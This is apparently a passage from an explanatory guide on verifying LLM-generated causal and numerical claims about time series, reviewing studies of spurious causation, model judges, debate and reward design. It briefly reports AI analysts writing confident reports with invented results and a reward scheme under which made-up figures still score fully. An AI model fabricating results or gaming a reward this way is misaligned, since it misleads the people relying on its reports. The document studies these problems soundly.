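| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Medical knowledge doesn't explain the ratings. Some lists concerned real drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, and a model that rates paracetamol above zero may be using sound medical knowledge, but the ratings were no lower for invented medicines and diseases. Zero is also a strict standard, because equal recovery rates among 20 patients do not rule out a small effect and models may avoid the ends of a scale, but neither reason justifies an average rating of 76. Carro and colleagues included no lists in which the treatment worked, so the test can't show whether the models would have rated an effective treatment higher. All three models date from 2024.

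The wording of the question matters too. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) had the same three models write headlines for 100 research summaries about meaningless correlations. Gemini claimed a cause in 34% of its headlines and GPT-4o mini in 35%, while Claude did so less often. All three claimed causes more often when the prompt wrongly described the relationship as causal. A user who asks "Why did the takeover make the share fall?" is also assuming a cause, so a reviewer should read the question as well as the answer.

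The more recent survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to infer causes where there are none. It suggests that they learn this from ordinary writing, which marks causes with words such as "therefore" but rarely mentions that two events are unrelated. (GPT-5.2 also overrated connections between events in the study by Mai and colleagues described earlier.) Some of the Qwen models make the opposite error and name no cause even when the context supports one. A fair test needs cases with and without a real cause, since a model that always answered "insufficient information" would get a perfect score on the lists Carro and colleagues used.

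A model explaining a price move can easily pick a news story just because it is about the right subject. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that searches for the article that best explains a price move in a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. The article should be relevant, appear before the move and point in the same direction. In one case, a contract on an interest-rate rise in Japan went from 0.690 to 0.844 after an article reported that the central bank would discuss such a rise. In another, a contract on the cryptocurrency Ethereum reaching $6,000 fell from 0.320 to 0.225, and the system chose an article reporting that Ethereum was trading flat. It often chose the same article for other Ethereum contracts, whether they had risen or fallen, so the article does not explain either kind of move.

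### Scoring explanations when nobody has the answer

Carro and colleagues could check the ratings because they had created the data and knew the correct answers. Nobody has those answers for a real market, so *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an indirect test called LUCID. The test covers 937 news events from 2018 to 2025 and 20 market indicators, including gold, oil, government bonds and the main US share indices.

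For each event, six models received a short news summary and the previous 63 trading days of data for every indicator. Each model had to draw a causal graph, with arrows from the event to the indicators it would affect directly and from those indicators to others. It also had to mark the direction of each effect, explain the mechanism, and choose whether the effects would last 7 or 15 days.

Zheng and colleagues then had another model, Qwen3.8-27B, forecast the indicators twice, once from past values alone and once from past values and the graph. They removed the news, the indicators' names and the explanations, so the graph contained only arrows and directions between numbered series. If a graph captured something real about the event, adding it should have improved the forecast.

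They compared the forecasts with reality in two ways. One was the average forecast error, |forecast − actual| / s, where s is the indicator's usual standard deviation. The other was how closely the forecast market resembled the real one in the typical size and spread of its daily returns:

distance = √((m − m′)² + (b − b′)²)

Here m is the median daily return and b is the average distance from that median, and m′ and b′ are the same quantities in the forecast. The table shows how much each measure changed when the forecaster also received the graph. A negative number is an improvement.

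| Model that drew the graphs | Average forecast error | Distance from real returns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.0% | −2.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.9% | +6.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.9% | +3.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.3% | +0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.5% | +3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.7% | +6.9% |

No model's graphs improved both measures. Zheng and colleagues used two kinds of control graph to test whether the partial gains came from the graphs' content. A shuffled graph keeps the original's shape but mixes up the indicators and randomizes the directions. A mismatched graph is one the same model drew for a different event. Llama 3.3 70B's real graphs gave a lower average error than either control, so they probably contained some information specific to the event. GPT-5's mismatched graphs increased the spread of the errors by 0.8%, compared with 2.2% for its real graphs, but this difference is well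 within the margin of error.

A poor score could also mean that the forecaster can't use a good graph. To test this, Zheng and colleagues built reference graphs in hindsight, from what the markets did after each event. These cut the average error by 13.6%, while shuffled versions raised it by 12.1%, so the forecaster can use a good graph. But the test was generous, because the hindsight graphs took the directions of their direct effects from the first day after the event, which was part of what the forecaster had to predict. The average error without a graph was also about six to eight times as large as in the main test, which left more room for improvement. A correct graph drawn in advance might help much less.

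LUCID therefore measures whether a graph is useful for forecasting, not whether it is true, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. A false graph may help by luck, and a true one may not help if the market had already reacted by the end of the event day, or because the arrows don't show how large each effect is. The scores are therefore weak evidence that any particular explanation was wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini also ran at low reasoning effort, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model.

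Llama 3.1 8B generated the same explanation, "Investors seek safe-haven assets, increasing gold demand", for 87 different events. One was Russia's announcement in February 2022 that it was withdrawing some troops from the Ukrainian border, when an analyst attributed weaker gold demand to easing tension. Another was the crash of March 2020, when investors sold gold to raise cash. The model also generated an explanation that the dollar "strengthens" after a dispute with China, but labeled the effect as downward.

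For direct effects, Llama 3.1 8B reused an explanation word for word 58% of the time, GPT-5 12.5% and Gemini 0.05%. Gemini still relied heavily on a few links between events and indicators, so varied wording doesn't prove that a model analyzed each event separately. The batch test for repeated figures, described earlier, also works for explanations, especially if the batch includes events with opposite implications.

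### Should a model decide what caused what?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that a language model should not decide whether a causal link exists or which way it runs, and that its output should not influence the statistical method that does decide. Their paper is about causal discovery, which means working out from data which variables affect which.

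Part of their argument is theoretical. A language model learns the probability of each word given all the words before it, while a causal graph gives the probability of each variable given only its direct causes:

P(text) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

P(variables) = P(X₁ | direct causes of X₁) × … × P(X_n | direct causes of X_n)

In their example, rain makes the ground wet and the wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help predict how people walk, but a language model still takes the word "rain" into account. This argument is not decisive. The formula for text holds for all writing, including a correct causal analysis, so it can't show that a model is unable to produce one.

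Their experiment is better evidence. Some researchers combine a model's beliefs with data by adding two scores:

total score of a graph = fit to the data + agreement with the model's beliefs

Wu and colleagues used 14 small standard datasets to test whether the data outweigh GPT-4's mistakes, as they are supposed to. Most of the mistakes remained when the prompts used general background text from sources such as Wikipedia. Carefully edited prompts led to fewer mistakes, but only because they stated the causal relationships accurately, so the model was repeating an answer it had been given. Wu and colleagues think this explains many of the good results in other papers.

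*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found signs of recall. Four models, now old, did much worse on causal questions about news published after their training than on older tests. Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% on the harder set, but that set also contained misleading false causes, so the questions may have been more difficult as well as newer.

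One reason to use a language model to test a causal claim is that data alone often can't show which way the cause runs. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models given only the variables' names distinguished cause from effect better than other methods did. For example, a model can identify that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse, which the measurements alone may not show. The model may only be recalling this, but doctors also rely on knowledge that doesn't come from the patient's own record.

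Prasad and colleagues go further and remove the names by replacing the events in two sequences, X and Y, with random symbols. They then have a language model calculate how probable the sequences are in each order. If log P(X) + log P(Y | X) is larger than log P(Y) + log P(X | Y), they conclude that X caused Y. This worked better than standard algorithms on several sets of time series. But the method assumes that one sequence directly causes the other, so it can't detect a coincidence or a common cause.

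Capable models can also avoid inferring causation from correlation. In one example from Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max assessed the strength and timing of a correlation and did not call it causal. The time-series language model Time-MQA accepted the causal claim, even though its answer included the caveat that it had no statistical test to support the claim.

Wu and colleagues let a language model suggest where an algorithm should search, and report that this gave faster and better results as long as the data alone determined the score. A reviewer can similarly have the model list possible causes and the evidence that would distinguish them, then use a test on the data to decide among them. The test is needed because background knowledge may establish that weak earnings often lower share prices, but not that they caused a particular drop.

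### Five steps for checking a causal claim

1. State the claim and its rivals. Write down the supposed cause, the series, the size of the effect and the period. Then list the other explanations, including coincidence, a common cause, reverse causation and regression to the mean.
2. Check the timing. The cause has to come before the change, and investors can react to news only once someone knows it. An earnings report published on Wednesday evening can't explain a fall on Wednesday morning unless the news leaked or investors expected it.
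3. Find a comparison that the cause did not affect, such as the wider market, similar patients without the treatment or the same patient in earlier weeks.
4. Estimate the effect as the difference between what happened and what the comparison predicts, with a margin of error.
5. Try to refute the result. Repeat the calculation for dates when nothing happened and for series that the cause could not have affected. If similar "effects" appear there, the original one means little.

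The next three methods can help with the comparison and the estimate. A model that can run code can apply any of them, but the reviewer has to check that the method fits the claim.

### Granger causality

Granger causality suits two long series measured over the same period. A series x "Granger-causes" a series y if past values of x improve the prediction of y beyond what y's own past can do. An analyst fits two equations, where p is the number of past values in each series:

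own past only: y_t = a + b₁y_t₋₁ + … + b_p y_t₋p + error

own past and x: y_t = a + b₁y_t₋₁ + … + b_p y_t₋p + c₁x_t₋₁ + … + c_p x_t₋p + error

Let S₁ be the sum of squared errors from the equation without x, S₂ the sum from the equation with x, and n the number of values predicted. The test statistic is:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / p] / [S₂ / (n − 2p − 1)]

Suppose an analyst predicts 100 values of y from two past values of y, and adding two past values of x reduces the sum of squared errors from 120 to 108. Then F = (12 / 2) / (108 / 95), or about 5.3. This is above the 5% threshold of about 3.1, so x helps to predict y.

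The name "Granger causality" is misleading because the test measures only whether one series helps predict another. Suppose an infection raises a patient's heart rate in the morning and her temperature in the afternoon. Her heart rate will help predict her temperature without affecting it. If investors expect poor earnings and sell early, the share price will "Granger-cause" the earnings. The standard test can also give false results for series that drift like random walks, and it misses effects that occur within a single time step. Nor can the test explain a single event, such as Thursday's fall.

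### Event studies

An event study estimates how much of a share's movement remains after allowing for the market. The analyst uses earlier returns, often from several months before the event, to estimate alpha (α), the share's average return when the market is flat, and beta (β), how much the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. Then:

expected return = α + β × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

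Suppose a share falls 6% on the day its finance director resigns, while the market falls 4%. With a beta of 1.2 and an alpha of zero, the expected return is 1.2 × −4% = −4.8%. The abnormal return is −6% − (−4.8%) = −1.2%. If the share's daily abnormal returns usually have a standard deviation of 1.5%, this one is 0.8 standard deviations below zero. Under a normal distribution, an abnormal return at least this large in either direction happens on about 42% of days.

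A model that writes "the share fell 6% because the finance director resigned" attributes the whole fall to the resignation, although the market accounts for four fifths of it and the rest is within the share's normal variation. The resignation may still have had an effect. A rough 95% margin of error puts that effect between −4.1% and +1.7%, so the causal claim is unverifiable. The estimate also depends on beta. If beta were 1.5, the expected return would be −6%, which would account for the whole fall.

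Even a large abnormal return shows only that something unusual happened to the share. Daily prices can't separate the effects of two pieces of company news released on the same day. If investors expected the news, part of its effect came earlier. Extending the period to catch slow reactions adds noise, because the standard deviation of the total abnormal return grows with the square root of the number of days.

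### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series compares the course of one series before and after a change, such as a new medicine or a new hospital policy. The usual equation is:

y_t = b₀ + b₁t + b₂D_t + b₃(t − T)D_t + error

T is the first period after the change, and D_t is 0 before T and 1 from T onward. The coefficient b₁ is the slope before T, b₂ is the sudden change in level, and b₃ is the change in slope.

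Suppose a patient's weekly average glucose is 160, 158, 156 and 154. She then starts a new medicine, and the next four weeks are 142, 140, 138 and 136. The four-week average falls from 157 to 139, so a model might attribute the whole drop of 18 to the medicine. But her glucose was already falling by 2 a week. If that trend had continued, her week 5 average would have been 152 instead of 142, so the medicine's estimated effect is a drop of 10, with no change in slope.

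The estimate assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, which four weeks of data can't establish. If the patient also changed her diet in week 5, the estimate will include the effects of both the diet and the medicine. If she started the medicine because of an unusually bad week, regression to the mean will make it look more effective than it is. Autocorrelation can make the margin of error too small. Comparing her with a similar patient who did not start the medicine would help check the assumption about the trend. A longer record from before the change would help check both that assumption and whether the week was unusually bad.

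### Why did Netflix shares fall?

The Netflix example from Kong and colleagues, described earlier, shows how the five steps work on a real question. Their paper places the 15% fall "over the past week" in its introduction, but over more than six weeks in its appendix. TimesLIVE's *Netflix offers all-cash deal for Warner Bros to keep Paramount at bay* (2026) dates the fall from the announcement of the Warner Bros. deal on 5 December, and gives a closing price of $88 on Friday, 16 January. The claim to test is that the deal caused this fall.

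Rival explanations include a fall in the whole market or in media shares, doubts about Netflix's existing business, and a decline that began before December. Concern that the deal would distract managers is one way the deal could have lowered the price, so it is not a rival explanation.

The timing rules out some explanations that a model could easily find in the news. Fortune (2026) reported that investors disliked Netflix's decision to help pay for the deal by stopping share buybacks. Netflix disclosed the decision with its quarterly results on Tuesday, 20 January, after the 15% fall. The decision and the results may each help explain the further 4.9% drop that evening, but either can explain the earlier fall only if investors had expected it.

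When Kong and colleagues gave the case to GPT-5.2, it retrieved prices only from 29 December onward, so it had no data for the day of the announcement or the three weeks after it. No later calculation could make up for the missing data. A reviewer who checked the dates in the file would have found the problem at once.

The comparison requires the market's return over the same 28 trading days. If the market was flat, the whole 15% fall remains unexplained. If the market fell 5% and Netflix's beta was 1.2, the market accounts for 6 percentage points and leaves 9 unexplained. Large moves are also more likely over 28 days than over one. If Netflix's daily residuals had a standard deviation of 1.5%, as in the earlier example, the standard deviation over 28 days would be 1.5% × √28, or about 7.9%. An unexplained fall of 15% would then be 1.9 standard deviations, and one of 9% only 1.1. The return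 on the day of the announcement would be a more sensitive test, although it would miss any slower reaction.

Later events provided an unusually good test of the claim. If the deal had been holding the price down, the shares should have risen when it collapsed. On 26 February Netflix refused to match a higher offer from Paramount Skydance, and Netflix shares rose 10% in extended trading, according to Reuters' *Netflix declines to raise offer after Warner Bros says Paramount bid superior* (2026). International Business Times' *Netflix Stock Surges 13.8% as Company Walks Away from Warner Bros* (2026) reports that they closed the next day at $96.24, up 13.8%. With a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, that is a rise of about nine standard deviations, far too large to be ordinary noise.

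The rebound doesn't show how much of the original fall was due to the deal. Netflix was also due a break-up fee, which could have raised the price by itself. *Netflix (NFLX) Soars 13.7% After Dropping Warner Bros Bid* (Ballesteros, 2026) notes that the shares had also risen on each of the three previous days. Investors may have expected the withdrawal, or there may have been another reason. A fall of almost 15% to $88 implies a starting price of about $103, so even after the rebound the shares were still about 7% lower than before the deal.

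A model that wrote "Netflix fell 15% because of the Warner Bros. deal" would therefore be partly right, but it would not have enough evidence to attribute the full 15% to the deal. A supported version would be: "Netflix shares fell almost 15% in the six weeks after the company announced the deal and rose 13.8% on the first trading day after it withdrew. The rebound suggests that the deal had lowered the price, but these figures do not show by how much."

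## Using a model to check a model

Checking the Netflix claim took prices, dates, news reports and several calculations. Few readers would do that for every sentence of an analysis, but a second model, or the same model on a second pass, could do much of it within minutes.

In *Position*, the February 2025 version of their paper on time-series reasoning, Kong, Yang and colleagues proposed self-checking as a remedy for hallucination in fields such as finance and healthcare. They argued that a model that can reason about causes and context can cross-check its own output and flag or correct errors. They also described a procedure in which the model proposes possible causes of an anomaly, then works backward to test each one against the data.

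The proposal is most convincing for errors that recalculation would miss. A program run on share prices that aren't adjusted for a stock split will confirm a model's report of a crash, but a model that can account for splits could flag it. One of the paper's examples uses the rule that holiday promotions raise sales by 20–30%. After reporting a rise of 250%, a model could detect the conflict with this rule and check for a wrong column or a misplaced decimal point.

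But knowing what is normal helps catch only errors that look abnormal. Several models reported a PR interval of 160 ms and a normal rhythm for the patient with atrial fibrillation. Both were false, but they were consistent with each other and with a healthy heart, so a plausibility check would not have caught them. The paper also acknowledges that language models cannot perform true calculations, although current models can run code instead.

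In the later version of the paper, Kong and colleagues warn that model judges can miss errors specific to time series. In the appendix, they also try human feedback over several turns. A model answered a multiple-choice question correctly but relied partly on assumptions about the range of values and the trend. A person then told it to compare the sampling interval and time span with the required number of readings. (Hourly readings for a week, for instance, must give 168 values.) The model could then rule out options by arithmetic, and after a further prompt it separated decisive evidence from weak evidence.

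The feedback improved the reasoning, but this is a single example, and the answer was right from the start. The person also chose the decisive check, so the example shows that a model can carry out a good check when someone suggests it, which is easier than finding one itself.

### Four ways to arrange the check

| Design | How it works | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The model rereads its answer and revises it | Contradictions within the answer | A misreading that the model repeats |
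| Repeated sampling | The model answers several times, and software keeps the most common answer | Slips that vary from run to run | Errors that the model makes nearly every time |
| Separate judge | Another model grades the answer | Errors that the second model does not share | Errors that both models make, and anything missing from the judge's input |
| Debate | Several models criticize one another's answers before settling on one | Errors that at least one model notices and can demonstrate | Errors that all of them share, or that a persuasive model defends |

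Self-review should have caught TimeOmni-1's mistake about which of two ranges was larger, because the answer contradicted the model's own figures. Self-review can also catch fabricated patterns. When o3 graded the rules it had proposed for random numbers, it rejected many of them, though it had more information then than when it proposed them.

Repeated sampling helps only if the errors vary. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and its errors are independent. The majority of five answers will then be right 84% of the time. If the model always gets the same 30% of questions wrong in the same way, five answers are no better than one. Repetition exposed the problem with ChatGPT's grades for Fowler's heart, but it revealed less about Claude's grades, which varied less.

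A separate judge needs the series as well as the text. From the text alone, it can assess only whether the analysis is clear, consistent and plausible, which a hallucinated analysis can also be.

### Why shared errors survive agreement

If three models independently agree that a share's volatility rose in March, their agreement is strong evidence. If they agree because all three misread the same chart, it is hardly better than one opinion. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much agreement is worth. They made ten judges from five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt, and had them choose the better of two responses in 1,133 pairs with trusted labels. They then calculated:

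effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are independent to 1 if the judges always err together. For these judges r was 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. This figure measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how often the majority is right.

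More accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91–93% of 400 pairs correctly, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs, barely more than the single-judge average of 92%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority vote was right on only 68%, below the single-judge average of 71%.

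Choosing models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, less often than the three leading models alone.

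Using a different type of judge doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster decision models. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high reasoning effort. Some of these may not be errors. If the labelers followed unstated conventions or disagreed with one another, every judge may reasonably disagree with a label for the same reason.

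These three studies did not use time series, but the ECG results described earlier suggest the same problem. If every model reports a PR interval of 160 ms, a vote among them will confirm that value whether or not it is correct. Several calculations by one model can also share a weakness. In an example from Kong and colleagues, a model used the lag between two river series, a Granger test and the order of their peaks as evidence that one series drove the other. All three results came from the same two series, so rain that reached one gauge before the other could have produced all of them.

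### Debate with and without calculation

Trirat, Kwak and colleagues (2026) tested debate on time series in *Multimodal Collaborative Debate for Zero-Shot Time Series Reasoning*. On question-answering tasks, GPT-4.1 mini was right 72.2% of the time by itself and 67.7% when several copies debated. Debate raised classification accuracy from 29.6% to 34.0%, but it did not reliably correct mistakes on its own.

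Their own system, TS-Debate, scored 83.3% on question answering with the same model. One analyst works from the text, one from charts and one from the numbers. They first work alone, then read one another's reports and revise their own. Three reviewers then use tools to check the claims against the data, and a final model, instructed not to count votes, weighs the evidence.

Access to tools explains only part of the improvement. On a smaller sample, a single model with the same tools scored 58% on question answering, an ordinary debate with tools scored 67%, and TS-Debate scored 83%. Making reviewers check each important claim probably helped, though the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the other features. TS-Debate did significantly worse than the strongest alternative on weather forecasting and filling in missing readings, two tasks that required exact values.

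Agreement among the reviewers was also weak evidence that an answer was right. On questions with definite answers, TS-Debate was right 62.5% of the time when reviewers had flagged a conflict and only 53.6% when they had found none. Trirat and colleagues take this as a sign that checking resolves disagreements, but conflicts may instead have been more common on easier tasks. Either way, someone who checked only the flagged answers would have missed most of the errors.

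The reviewers marked 94.5% of 28,741 claims as verified, yet many of the answers were wrong. Either the reviewers were too lenient or the analysts often drew false conclusions from true observations. Checking claims one by one cannot catch a false conclusion unless the reviewer also checks the step that leads to it.

### Can models judge what they cannot write?

Sivalingam and colleagues built TSQueryBench to test whether models judge explanations of time series better than they write them, and concluded that they do. The benchmark has 500 artificial series, 50 for each of ten question types, and each series has 100 to 500 readings. The types include questions about spikes, seasonal drops, changes in the average or volatility, and the order of events.

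For each series, a program wrote three explanations. The correct one put the true figures into a fixed template. The partly correct one changed each figure by up to 15%. The incorrect one used long, hedged sentences to deny the pattern, misplace it or describe it wrongly. Each of six models then had to write its own explanation (generation), pick the best of the three (ranking), and label each of the three separately as correct, partly correct or incorrect (scoring). One person graded the generated explanations.

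| Model | Generation | Ranking | Scoring | Scoring, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% | −7% |

The models were worst at explaining changes in volatility. Four of the six got none of the 50 questions right, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, got two. The grading was strict. When the standard deviation of one series fell from 7.17 to 3.25 around reading 45, Qwen 3 8B wrote that volatility had fallen, but it placed the fall at reading 34 and gave no standard deviations, so its answer counted as incorrect. It picked the right explanation of the same series when given the three ready-made ones. Across all the volatility questions, the models ranked the ready-made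 explanations correctly 36% to 62% of the time.

Raw accuracy favors judging over writing, because a judge that guesses among three options will be right a third of the time, while a writer that guesses will almost never produce the right date and figures. The last column of the table corrects for this with the formula (accuracy − 1/3) / (2/3), which gives 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect score. After the correction, four models are better at scoring explanations than at generating them, by 4 to 20 points, and the other two are much worse at scoring. Claude 3 Haiku got exactly 33% on four question types, which is what a judge would get by giving every explanation the same label.

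Even the better scores may not come from reading the data. A judge could recognize the incorrect explanations by their long, hedged wording, then guess at random between the other two labels. This method would score 67% without looking at the series, and only Qwen scored higher.

Some of the partly correct explanations also contradict themselves. In one, the average moves from 8.66 to 21.37, "roughly 109.69%", but that would be an increase of 147%. A judge could catch this by checking the arithmetic in the sentence. Removing the series from the judge's prompt would show how much these clues help the judge, but the paper reports no such test.

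Judges did poorly when the question was which spike in the series was largest, one of the easiest for a program to answer. Qwen picked the right explanation 38% of the time, and two models scored 15% and 16% when labelling each explanation separately, far below chance. In a separate test on 100 series with one to ten anomalies each, Qwen counted the anomalies correctly in 12% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in 45%. Models overcounted more often than they undercounted. The results show that some models can often recognize a good explanation among three artificial ones and others cannot, which is not enough to conclude that judging is reliable.

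### Leading models as judges

None of those six models is among the leaders today. The audit by Chen and colleagues provides better evidence for a strong judge, because GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always agreed with a person on individual claims. The prompt required the judge to cite numerical evidence whenever it called a claim supported or contradicted, which makes its verdicts easier to check. But the claims came from two small models, and a leading model's errors may be harder to spot.

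A judge can also agree with the correct labels most of the time without catching any errors. If 90 of 100 claims are true, a judge that approves all of them is right 90% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers and found that raw agreement exceeded agreement corrected for chance by 33 to 41 percentage points for every model. A model's rank also moved by as many as 14 places between benchmarks, so success on a general test is weak evidence that a judge will read glucose data well.

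The same study found that judges that gave stable verdicts often had a strong position bias, meaning they favored an answer because of where it appeared in the prompt. Repeating the test reveals this bias only if the answers are swapped. The preference for longer answers, an older problem, had almost disappeared in all 21 models.

Human checks are still needed when the judge model has a correct answer to compare with. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), people labelled 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect, and language models graded the same answers with access to the correct ones. On the stricter of two measures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people on 68.7% of answers and Llama 3.1 8B on 50.0–54.2%. On the looser measure, which treated correct and incomplete answers alike, both agreed with people on 82–84%. Both models are old, but the gap shows that almost-right answers are the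 hardest to label, and many numerical errors are of that kind.

*FinTradeBench* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, has its judge compare each answer with the evidence available at the time in question, instead of with a reference answer. This suits market commentary, since several explanations may be reasonable and a judge given later information could penalize a sound analysis. The paper also validates the judge against blinded human ratings.

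### Rewarding steps as well as answers

Kong and colleagues' proposal might work better if developers trained models to reason carefully about time series. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the software scores only the final answer, a response with false reasoning can still get full marks. *Time Series Reasoning via Process-Verifiable Thinking Data Synthesis and Scheduling* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriTime, a training method that also rewards some intermediate steps.

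The model must follow six steps: identify the task, name the patterns that matter, analyze the series, give a preliminary answer, look for mistakes, and state its final answer. Each response can earn up to 15 points.

| What earns points | Maximum | What the software compares |
|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 4 | The response with a template and a target length |
| Final answer | 5 | The answer with the correct one |
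| Preliminary answer and the answer after self-checking | 3 | Both answers with the correct one |
| Identifying the task | 1 | The stated goal with a label taken from another model's reasoning |
| Naming relevant patterns | 2 | The names of the patterns with a prepared list |

Only the last two rows score the content of the reasoning. Together they are worth 3 of the 15 points, and neither checks a statement against the data. One sample question asks whether a jump in cloud cover at readings 204 to 206 is an anomaly. A model could name "sudden increase" as the relevant pattern, make up the size of the increase and answer "yes". If "yes" is correct, the made-up size does not lower the score, because VeriTime does not score the analysis of the series, in order to give the model room to explore.

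VeriTime does not score how well a model looks for mistakes either, although self-checking depends on it. According to the title of a 2024 paper by Tyen and colleagues, which Zhou and colleagues cite, language models cannot find reasoning errors but can correct them when told where they are. Newer models may be better at finding errors. The result fits the feedback example above, in which the person located the weak point.

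The method raised overall accuracy on three kinds of question about artificial series, from 41.0% to 82.9% for the small model Qwen2.5-3B and from 75.5% to 86.6% for Qwen3-4B. Most of this gain doesn't require rewards for reasoning, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions with short answers brought the two models to 78.3% and 82.2%. On real ECGs, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 15.2% to only 30.3%, with four classes to choose from.

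Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy at naming the relevant patterns also rose, from 45.0% after a brief first round of training on a tenth of the data to 65.2%. When the researchers removed the reward for naming patterns, accuracy on the final answers fell by about 19% on average. Knowing what to look for evidently helps a model answer, but a model can correctly name "volatility" as relevant and still measure it incorrectly.

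The labels for the intermediate steps come largely from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and its reasoning on questions it answered correctly. Three model judges, including GPT-5, rated samples of that reasoning and gave average scores between 3.7 and 5.0 out of 5. The prompt's answer form has a field for grounding in the data, but the published results include no score for it. The results therefore show better answers and better choices of what to examine, but not whether the statements about the series became more accurate. An audit like the one by Chen and colleagues could settle that. Their audit found that only about half the claims of TimeOmni-1, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, were supported.

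### When a judge is enough

A program should check every claim that can be recalculated from the data, such as a value, date, percentage, average, maximum or change in volatility. A model can write the program, as long as someone checks that the program uses the right column and period.

A judge is more useful for tasks that a program does badly. It can split a report into claims, work out which period "since the new medicine" refers to, find causal claims and compare the wording with the program's output. If the output shows that volatility rose from 1% to 2%, a judge can flag a sentence that calls it stable. For a causal claim, it can list rival explanations and point out missing evidence, but judging the cause plausible cannot replace a comparison with the market or with untreated patients.

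A judge alone may be enough when a single error does little harm. For example, a developer comparing two prompts for writing summaries can have the judge grade 500 summaries from each. If the judge makes mistakes equally often on both, the better prompt should still score higher. A judge alone is not enough for one patient's report or one large trade, because a judge that is accurate on average can still be wrong about that one case.

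Before relying on a judge, a firm or hospital can test it on its own reports. A reviewer takes 60 statements known to be true and changes a value, date or direction in 30 of them, keeping the style the same so that the wording doesn't reveal which ones are false. The judge labels all 60 once with the time series and once without it. If it does equally well both times, it is not using the data. Even a judge that catches all 30 errors could miss nearly one in ten errors of the same kind, because a judge with that miss rate would catch all 30 about 5% of the time.

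## Deciding what to flag and what a person must review

Once the checks have labeled every statement in a report, someone has to decide what the reader will see. In the report on twelve weeks of heart rates, the data contradict "it peaked in week 12", so a reviewer should delete that claim or replace it with the true peak, 65 in week 8. The data can't confirm or rule out "you slept poorly". If the user has sleep records elsewhere, the reviewer can mark the claim as unverified until someone checks them. Otherwise, the reviewer should delete it.

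A claimed upward trend in those heart rates should be reported as "no finding", since about one in six shuffles gave a line at least as steep. Developers have to permit that answer, because models labeled far more random series as random when the prompt allowed it. A good "no finding" describes the test, as in "No clear trend in twelve weekly averages, which are too few to rule out a small one."

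Softening a claim works when it goes further than the evidence. If a news item shows that a company reported weak earnings on Wednesday evening, "the share fell because of weak earnings" can become "the share fell the day after the company reported weak earnings". Adding "probably" to the original claim would not help, because the prices don't show that the cause is probable either.

A person should decide whether to accept a claim if checking it requires expert judgment, as with an odd wave in an ECG, or if an error could do serious harm.

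Deleting a false reason can leave the conclusion it supported in the report. Irankhah and colleagues used a program to remove unsupported criteria from ECG reports, but it did not change the diagnoses. Anyone who deletes a statement should therefore check what relied on it. They should also log the deleted text, because a report that lost half its sentences deserves less trust than one that lost none.

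### What a useful flag shows

A useful flag shows the reviewer the claim, the data it refers to, the calculation and the result, because a flag that reads only "low confidence" gives them nothing to check.

| Part of the flag | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Volatility was stable" |
| Data | 100 daily returns, days 1–80 and days 81–100 |
| Calculation | Standard deviation of each period |
| Result | 1%, then 2%, so the data contradict the claim |

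The result should come from the log of the program that ran. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), some AI analysts wrote confident reports with entirely invented results. The researchers then gave an auditing model the full record of code and outputs so it could match each reported figure to a real calculation.

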